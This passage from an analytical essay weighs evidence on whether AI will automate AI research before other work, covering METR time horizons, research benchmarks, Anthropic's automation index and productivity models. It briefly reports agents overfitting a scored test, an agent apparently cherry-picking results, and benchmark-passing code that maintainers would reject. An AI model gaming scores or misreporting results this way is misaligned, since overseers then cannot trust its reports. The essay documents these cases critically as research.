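| Science | Multiple-choice questions written by experts | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software |
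| Driving | Tesla's driver-assistance system | Not comparable with the others | About 20 months |
| Video | Questions about clips of up to an hour | No meaningful horizon | None |

Video has no meaningful horizon because longer videos were only slightly harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on clips of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of skill. METR also collected scores for 18 robotics tasks, using the length of the demonstration supplied with each task as the human time, but drew no separate conclusion about robots.

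The human times behind the table vary in quality. For its own software tasks, METR timed paid professionals. For competition mathematics, METR's Thomas Kwa attempted 28 problems and got 24 right. For competitive programming, he assumed that easy, medium and hard problems take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, as they had when he was preparing for job interviews. For computer use, METR divided the length of recorded demonstrations by 0.72, because people completed only 72% of the tasks.

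For driving, METR used a different calculation, multiplying the average time between disengagements, when a person takes over from the system, by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If failures are equally likely at every moment and come every 100 minutes on average, the car has a 50% chance of driving 69 minutes without one. The data came partly from surveys of drivers, who may switch the system on only when they expect it to work well. Tesla is also an imperfect stand-in for the field, since METR thought Waymo, a competitor of Tesla, was probably far ahead.

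The human completion times are so rough that a domain's level could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Errors of that size can't explain a fifty-fold gap between coding and computer use.

Later evidence covers more kinds of work but doesn't yet give growth rates. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models, drew on conversations from November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the model had succeeded. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, much as they do in METR's tests. The sample included coursework, writing and office administration as well as programming, so length seems to predict difficulty for AI well beyond software. But Claude was judging its own work, and people probably avoid asking for long tasks that they expect it to fail. A sample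 from a single month also can't show which domain is improving fastest.

### Parallel lines and diverging lines

Two domains with the same doubling time form parallel lines on a logarithmic chart, even if their horizons are far apart. In early 2025, the horizon for computer use was about fifty times shorter than the one for software. That gap is between five and six doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, computer use stays almost two years behind, which is also the lag METR estimated.

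Under the amplification-first forecast, the length of task AI can finish should at first grow faster in coding and research than in other fields. Growth in the other fields should then speed up once automated research has produced better ways to train models for them. Under the broad-advance forecast, growth rates should stay similar across fields throughout. A coding lead that keeps growing would also fit the bottleneck forecast, but a later speedup in other fields would not. Under the other-capability-first forecast, growth would be fastest in something like hacking. METR's headline figure can't be used to test that prediction, because its suite mixes cybersecurity tasks with software engineering and machine learning.

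The ordering claim could still hold if the lines are parallel. If AI's progress on AI research stays two years ahead of its progress on office work, AI will still pass human experts at research first, and two years might be enough for automated research to transform everything else. A broad advance requires small gaps between domains as well as similar slopes. Even then, "superhuman" may correspond to a different horizon in each field. Computers overtook the best people at chess in 1997 but did not do so at Go until 2016, although the two games look closely related.

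METR's 2025 figures for work done on a computer slightly favour the broad-advance forecast, because mathematics, science questions, software and computer use all had similar growth rates. Driving fits amplification-first better, because Tesla's horizon only doubled over 20 months, while a horizon that doubles every four months would grow 32-fold in that time. But physical domains would also progress slowly if robotics were simply a harder engineering problem, whatever happens to AI research.

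The more basic limitation is that the figures stop in early 2025, when AI did only a small part of AI research, so the amplification claim did not yet predict any acceleration in other fields. Repeating the comparison with the models of late 2026 would be a much better test. Suppose the length of computer-use tasks that AI can finish had gone from doubling every four months to doubling every two, without a large increase in what companies spent on training for them. Amplification-first would predict that more strongly than any rival forecast.

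### Training on whatever is easy to score

A growing lead for coding might be unrelated to AI research. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. The method needs a quick way to score an enormous number of attempts. A computer can run tests on code or check a numerical answer within seconds. Nobody can score a choice of research direction that way, and experienced researchers may still disagree about it after seeing the results.

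Under every forecast, companies will train on tasks that are easy to score, so every forecast predicts that coding and mathematics will lead. A coding lead therefore barely helps to distinguish the forecasts (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Progress in mathematics supports this explanation, because the length of task AI can finish grew as quickly there as in software, although competition problems contribute little to building better models.

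If the explanation is right, AI's lead should also end partway through the research process, where scoring becomes difficult. METR's November results match this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Many evaluations designed by people might fail the same test, so this result would mean more with a human comparison. METR did compare models with people on another task, scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

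Ease of scoring cannot explain all the differences between domains. Nearly all the benchmarks in METR's comparison were easy to run and score, including those for computer use, where AI was far behind. In one analysis of 550 failures on a desktop benchmark, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had planned the right steps. Progress also sped up less than the explanation might suggest. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) describes having seen good arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. The doubling time did fall, from 185 days in 2024 to 135, but there was no large jump, and GPT-5's horizon was well under eight hours.

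Comparing domains that are equally hard to score would separate the two explanations. If people graded both tasks by hand and models still improved faster at designing experiments than at planning a marketing campaign, easier scoring could not be the reason.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite result. Most jobs are messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Performance on both improved at similar rates. None of the tasks was as messy as running a research project for several months.

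The time a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR gave contractors real problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would suggest. A 12-hour horizon measured on outsiders might correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours for an experienced member of the team. The difference matters for AI research because a company deciding whether to replace its researchers would compare AI with people who already know the project.

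Automatic scoring can also pass work that people would reject. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, its series of short research updates, that project maintainers would have refused about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a standard software benchmark's tests.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that in real research work the problem affects how fast AI's time horizon grows as well as how long it is. He compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's performance on work inside the two companies with benchmark-based estimates for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's estimate for the best model in September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts the internal horizon at about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon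 had also grown much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

If AI's horizon on real research tasks is 12 minutes and growing slowly, the ordering claim is doubtful, because research would no longer have the lead that coding tests seem to give it. But Naam had to extrapolate the benchmark horizon used for comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and this is a shaky basis beyond the range METR can measure. The 80% threshold also causes a problem when some tasks can't be done, which METR's carefully checked tasks mostly avoid. If a quarter of staff requests at every length were impossible or too vague to fulfil, even a perfect researcher would have an 80% horizon of zero. Timing and scoring people on the same requests would show how much of the gap comes from such requests.

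Anthropic's internal figures, by contrast, show rapid progress on messy work. The company sorts its staff's coding sessions by difficulty, and the hardest group consists of open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of problems may have changed as staff learned which ones to give Claude.

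## How AI compares with human researchers at AI research

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can finish, but it doesn't distinguish between the skills research requires. The ordering claim depends on three of them: carrying out an experiment someone else has specified, designing experiments to reach a given goal, and choosing the goal. Anthropic compares them to the stages of an employee's career. A new hire gets a task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced colleague gets a goal, such as finding why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

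AI has to be better than people at all three before it is superhuman at research. Otherwise the choice of goals could remain the last bottleneck.

### Carrying out a specified experiment

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

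The possible speedup depends on how wasteful the starting code is, so the 52-fold speedup doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. A perfect rewrite makes a program 50 times faster if 98% of its running time is avoidable, but only 1.25 times faster if 20% is. Companies have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from their largest training runs. Anthropic advises readers to ignore the absolute multiple and compare models with each other and with people on the same code.

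Improvements also multiply, so two changes that each double the speed make it 4 times as fast, and six make it 64 times as fast. Measured in doublings, Claude's speedup rose from 1.6 to 5.7 in a year, compared with 2 for the skilled person. That is still a large lead, although a person with two weeks instead of one day would probably find more improvements.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) produced a much smaller figure for similar work. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which adapts an existing model to a new use. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them 1.8 times faster. Both groups used AI, so the figure doesn't compare AI with people,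 but it is a better guide than the 52 to what a company gains by giving its staff a newer model.

Repeating published research is another test of execution. OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, tests whether models can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best model initially scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training scored 41% after 48 hours. CORE-Bench is easier because it supplies the code and data behind each paper. According to Anthropic, AI scored about 20% on it in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later.

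### Designing experiments towards a given goal

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, was an early attempt to compare people and AI at open-ended research problems under the same conditions. Each of its seven tasks came with a working but poor solution, a machine with one to six advanced chips, and a way to check the score. The best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

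By October 2026 AI was ahead of human researchers on *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test with a longer time limit. *TasteVal* separates designing experiments from coding them. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8) writes and runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data and training small language models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no company can train on them, but they published one unused task. In it, the researcher gets about five billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose the best 500 million to train on.

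The 24 recruited experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They used the same coding agent under the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing each side needed:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach it

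The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach that score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison was fairly hard on the models, because it measured their average run against the best human attempt. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

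Before December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled about every three months (interval: 1.7 to 5 months). This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is getting better at designing research at an increasing pace. It also matters for the bottleneck forecast, because a company that needs half as many chip hours to learn the same thing is less constrained by a chip shortage.

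However, growth in the models' final scores did not speed up. Relative to the expert's result, the scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows towards the end. If an expert reaches 95% of their final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 on the rest, a model that does about 5% better at every point would match that final score in 20 hours and earn a multiplier of 2. Small gains in quality can therefore produce large gains in efficiency, so any extrapolation of the three-month doubling should also consider the slower trend.

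The models also had weaknesses that don show up in the average. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts, who always had the scoring method, might also have done worse without it.

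Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model sort 540 of the models' submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component absent from the literature. The experts' submissions contained no such component either. Most of the experts and most of the better AI runs combined known methods, so a test of this length can't show whether AI lacks an originality that people have.

Scores are much lower on a newer and broader test. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents 45 tasks collected from about 60 AI researchers. Models are scored on how much of the gap they close between a working baseline and the best possible result. For example, if the baseline solves 11% of problems and the model's version solves 74%, the model has closed 71% of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score in December 2026, at 29.7%. On pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a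 model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The low scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the best possible result on a task can be unachievable, such as predicting text with no errors. Scores from human researchers on the same tasks would show whether a score of 30% is poor or excellent.

### Open research problems

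In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and tested hypotheses, designed every experiment, and shared findings with one another.

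The agents had far more working time than the two people, who together would have worked about 80 hours in an ordinary week. That matters little if a company can buy more agents. More seriously, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the kind Anthropic sells. With a clear score to aim at, the agents may have found methods that suited the small test better than the underlying problem. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

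Agents did much worse when they had to find a particular kind of new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked them to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. But this compares the agents with a discovery that succeeded, and most human researchers who tried to improve training in the same month probably didn't find anything as good.

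In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research without a clear score. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing per question, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. R&D World reports that the graders gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One grader, David Africa, called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had chosen its results after the fact.

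Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's attempt at their own question. Even so, an agent that can do the engineering but still produces a paper like this has a problem with judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that, by Amdahl's law, such weaknesses would keep the overall speedup small if they prove hard to fix.

### Judgement and the choice of goals

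Anthropic compared Claude's judgement with its researchers' judgement, using real sessions in which they had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Claude models were given only the work before the detour and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were rated better 51% of the time. Mythos Preview's were rated better 64% of the time in April 2026.

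Anthropic chose the 129 moments because the human choice had room for improvement, so these figures do not show that Claude now has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In another 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The choice of which moments to compare strongly affects the score. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good researchers who each choose badly one time in five, and a judge compares their choices, tossing a coin whenever both are good or both are bad. Ben wins 90% of the comparisons where Ana chose badly and 40% of those where she chose well, which averages to 50% over all moments because they are equally good. Claude won 64% and 20%, well below Ben's results. If one in five of the human's choices were bad, as with Ana, Claude would win about 29% overall. Real decisions don't divide so neatly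 into good and bad, but the example shows that a score above 50% on moments picked for human error isn't evidence that Claude matches human researchers.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments, but with only 129 moments, some of the rise could be luck. The researcher had already set the goal in all of these sessions, so the test measures the next step of an investigation, not the choice of what to investigate.

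*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing the choice of goals by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%. Most models did little better than chance, including some that lead on other tests. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 is probably behind experienced researchers, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

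The selection of pairs in this test favors the human researchers, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores. Before the researchers discussed the proposals and any pairs were filtered out, agreement was only 53%. If experts can barely agree on which project is better, their taste is an unreliable standard for AI, and AI might not need to improve much to choose as well as they do on ordinary decisions.

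A better test of a proposal would be what happens next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But this comparison measures how well models predict what researchers will do, so a model with much better ideas than the field would also score badly.

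### What would have convinced researchers in 2024

In August 2024, before most of these tests existed, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. He showed them tests then in development, such as implementing a more efficient version of a model's attention mechanism and debugging code for graphics chips. Six said that AI able to solve them could significantly automate AI research. Some described their work in ways that suggested such AI could take over half their hours. The other two were sceptical and wanted harder, more open-ended tasks.

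The researchers also proposed tests of their own:

- improving a large project in whatever way raises a key measure of performance
- responding to surprising results with useful follow-up experiments
- improving a dataset so that it trains a better model
- watching training runs for trouble and suggesting repairs
- working out from existing data how performance on a practical task grows with scale

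Five of them recommended measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools. The two most pessimistic about automation argued for this most strongly, while the two most optimistic preferred to test AI agents working alone.

Progress since then has been faster than even the optimists expected. They thought that within five years agents would turn a researcher's written description into a working experiment, and the coding agent in TasteVal did that after two. All eight expected automation over those five years to concentrate on implementation rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results, yet Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline in a test of designing and interpreting experiments. The sceptics can still point out that AI does badly on the kind of task they asked for, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on an open-ended question with no score.

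### From test scores to superhuman research

To conclude from these results that AI will soon be superhuman at research, one has to accept four premises.

One premise is that skill on small tasks with quick feedback carries over to large, slow ones. Scoring a TasteVal submission usually takes less than ten minutes, whereas a company may wait months to learn whether a decision about a major training run was right. Companies also make few such decisions, so there is little to practise on. In the premise's favour, companies test their ideas on small models first. Hiding the scoring method also cut the multipliers of an older and a newer model by similar proportions, so there was no sign that progress is slower on messier problems. But in the weak-to-strong project, an excellent small-scale result did not carry over.

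AI also has to become good at choosing goals, but people set the goals in every test that AI won. Anthropic replies that research taste may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI learned to do after failing for a while. That is possible, but forecasts based on these tests often assume it. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model. This raised the estimated chance that improving taste alone would make progress faster and faster from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at designing experiments, which the weak scores on TASTE do little to support.

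The scores are useful only if they measure research quality and not just another model's preferences. Claude was the judge in the next-step test and may favour reasoning that resembles its own. Anthropic checked for this with 127 extra moments and found that the judge often preferred the human choice, though it could still be too generous to Claude. TasteVal's multipliers and the code-speedup test avoid this problem because they rely on hidden data and running times. AI did worst where people set the standard, as in TASTE and Kirgis and colleagues' study. Either model judges are lenient or the questions that need human judges are harder. Anthropic could test this by asking researchers to regrade the 129 moments without telling them which suggestions came from Claude.

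Finally, the people in the comparison have to be good enough. TasteVal's experts had strong backgrounds, but the AI Futures Project defines a Superhuman AI Researcher by comparison with the best in the world. A day or two of reading also does not replace years of work on a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn forbade researchers from using AI, but a company has no reason to do so, and its choice is between AI alone and a good researcher with AI.

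Even if all four premises hold, the ordering claim requires AI to reach this level in AI research before it does in other fields, and hardly any of these tests cover another field. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested AI on political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This matches the split between design and choice of goals in AI research, and seeing it in a field that contributes nothing to building AI is slightly more probable under the broad-advance forecast. The evidence is weak because a political scientist who works with data does much the same kind of work as an AI researcher, and success in political science is a poor guide to when AI will be able to run a company or a military campaign.

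## How much research work AI does and how much more each researcher produces

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and these have risen even faster than the test scores. The figures are valuable because they describe real work, but they cover four different quantities that people often treat as one.

### Four quantities

The share of code written by AI is the percentage of lines of code that AI writes. The share of research led by AI is the percentage of tasks that AI mostly completes by itself after a person asks for a result. Uplift is how many times as much work a person produces with AI tools as without them. The speed of overall progress is how fast a company's models improve compared with an earlier period.

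Suppose an engineer spends two days a week writing code and three days planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. A coding agent then takes over all the coding and does it almost instantly. AI now writes 100% of her code. It leads 40% of her work, measured by the time the work used to take. A week's work now takes her three days, so her uplift is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. If her team's experiments still wait for chips, the company's models may improve no faster than before.

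Anthropic is the only company with a recent public figure for all four:

| Quantity | Latest figure for Anthropic | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 90% (September 2026) | Company records |
| Share of research led by AI | 26% (August 2026) | Ratings by Claude |
| Uplift per person | 4x (March 2026) | Estimates by 130 research staff |
| Speed of overall progress | About 2x (October 2026) | METR's assessment |

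*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes several meanings of uplift. A "serial labor acceleration" of 4 means that AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. A "parallel labor acceleration" of 4 means that AI is as useful as having four times as many equally good employees. This is much less useful, because a larger staff has to coordinate and some work can't be split up. A "current work acceleration" of 4 means only that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI.

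The last of these can be very large without the company gaining much, because people take on extra work when AI makes it easy. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

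### Amdahl's law

The formula for Amdahl's law is:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

Here a is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. Suppose AI does 80 days of a 100-day project ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so speeding up that part can't make the whole project more than 5 times faster.

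The law can also test claims about uplift. For a person to get four times as much done, AI has to speed up at least 75% of their work, and 75% is enough only if AI does that share instantly. If AI does its share ten times faster, it has to do 83% of the work.

The work left to people can also grow. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, counting only agents that staff used interactively. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents instead. The project in the example would take 38 days if checking AI's output added ten days, and the speedup would fall from 3.6 to 2.6.

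AI can also do some of the checking. Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change to its code. It tested Claude on bugs that people had missed and that had caused past incidents on its website, and found that Claude would have caught about a third of them.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index is part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of AI agents and gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic took the scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). (O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American occupations.)

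| Level | AI's part in a task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL1 | Occasionally convenient, for example for looking something up |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and checks everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
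| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains how Anthropic built the index in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator chose its automation level.

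By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, but Claude did none of it autonomously.

How explosive the rise looks depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 by August but only 26% had reached AL4, so nearly two thirds of it was just below the line. Suppose the true degree of automation across tasks follows a bell curve that moves up at a constant rate. Raising the share above the line from 1% to 26% takes a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. A second shift of that size would raise the share to 85%, and a third would raise it above 99%. The index could therefore rise by almost 60 percentage points in the next six months without any acceleration in automation, then level off.

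The levels are also open to interpretation. An engineer who corrects an agent five times in an afternoon could count as making the decisions (AL3) or just supervising (AL4). Assuming the same bell curve, a grader half a standard deviation more generous would have put the August figure at 44%, and one half a standard deviation stricter would have put it at 13%. A small change in strictness can't explain the rise from under 1%, but the exact August figure is uncertain.

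How finely Anthropic divides the work also matters. Suppose a project has ten steps, and Claude does all of them except choosing the experiment. The project might count as led by AI if it is treated as a single task, but counting each step separately would show that people still choose the experiment by themselves, and this could be the step that limits the pace. Epoch AI tries to split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It admits that its ratings are subjective and that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to start an intelligence explosion. Some tasks may not matter at all. For instance, AIs doing research might not need the summary memos that human researchers write for one another.

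Another problem is that Claude grades work done by Claude. If the grader were consistently too generous, every month's figure would be too high, but the trend would still be informative. However, a change of grader between months could shift the results, as could a change in how clearly agents describe their own work. The records may also favour AI, because agents leave detailed logs, whereas a researcher who rejects a bad idea without writing it down leaves none. Anthropic could check for bias by having staff regrade a sample. It also plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor the figures.

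Like other measures of how much research AI does, the index would do little to distinguish the amplification-first forecast from the bottleneck forecast, even if it were perfectly accurate. Claude's share of decisions about research direction would be more informative than the index's total.

### Code share and code output

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported in October 2026 that the share had passed 90% in September.

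These figures depend on what counts as code. In the spring Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more, but those estimates included scripts and experimental code that never reached the shared codebase. The 80% figure was conservative because the company's system for identifying Claude's work missed some of it. The remaining lines also included code generated by ordinary programs, so people typed less than 20% of the code.

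A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a large gain in productivity. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. The share also can't rise much further, so it is now almost useless as an indicator.

Output per engineer has no such ceiling. Lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the filing described by Infobae, the figure for the third quarter was over 45 times.

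A more than fivefold rise in one quarter is hard to interpret as a similar rise in useful work. It is also hard to reconcile with Claude's reported share of the code. If people had typed the remaining 10% themselves, they would have been writing up to 4.5 times as much code by hand as in 2024, just as agents were taking over the coding. Much of that remainder must come from programs or unidentified AI, or else Claude's true share is well above 90%. Anthropic said that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the total, but agents may write long-winded code anyway.

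Line counts don't measure whether the code was necessary, how long people spent checking it, or whether it helped to build a better model. Wilmers and colleagues do rule out the possibility that output rose only because the company hired more productive people. They followed the same employees over time and found that each one's output rose as they adopted new tools. But employees choose when to adopt a tool, and may do so when their work suits it.

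Sales staff at Anthropic also closed more deals each, and the company processed more contracts. The broad-advance forecast predicts gains in several kinds of work at once. But Anthropic is an unusual company because it builds AI and encourages everyone to use it, and a fast-growing business is likely to process more contracts anyway.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that the company's researchers often run several coding agents at once, contribute code faster and carry out more experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than code output and the number of experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

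### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out researchers' uplift from the eightfold rise in code. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them. Kwa assumes that research needs two inputs, code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas model,

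uplift = M^a

where M is how many times more code a researcher produces and a is the share of their time that they spent coding before AI. Kwa sets a at one half and makes the cautious assumption that AI helps with nothing except code. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on the time spent coding. If researchers had spent a third of their time on it, the uplift would be 2, and if they had spent a quarter, it would be about 1.7.

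Kwa then tried a more general model in which code can be harder or easier to substitute for other work. The ease of substitution is written σ (sigma). When σ is 0, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without more of everything else. When σ is high, they are more like butter and margarine. If AI makes coding s times faster per hour, and researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done, then

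uplift = (a × s^(σ − 1) + 1 − a)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

M = s^σ × uplift^(1 − σ)

With σ at 0, the formula for uplift becomes Amdahl's law. (At exactly 1 it breaks down, and the simpler Cobb-Douglas formula applies.) For M = 8 and a = 0.5, the two equations give these results:

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8 |
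| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes because the size of the coding speedup and the share of time spent coding offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have enough of it and move on to something else, so only an enormous speedup could explain eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the week coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough. Kwa considers a 23-fold speedup implausible, so he thinks σ is above 0.5.

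This also shows a limit of Amdahl's law. With σ at 0, researchers who had spent half their time on other work could at most double that work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that either researchers can replace some of their other work with code, for example by running ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or they are producing a lot of code they don't need.

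The figures in the table agree closely partly by coincidence, because they use an 8-fold rise. With a 45-fold rise, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12 if σ is 2, a range too wide to be much use. To produce 45 times as much code, researchers who used to code half the time would have to write at least 22 times as much per hour, even if they now did nothing else. That is close to the speedup Kwa dismissed as implausible a quarter earlier. Coding probably did get faster over the summer, since Anthropic released better models, but a growing amount of low-value code seems a more likely explanation for most of the jump.

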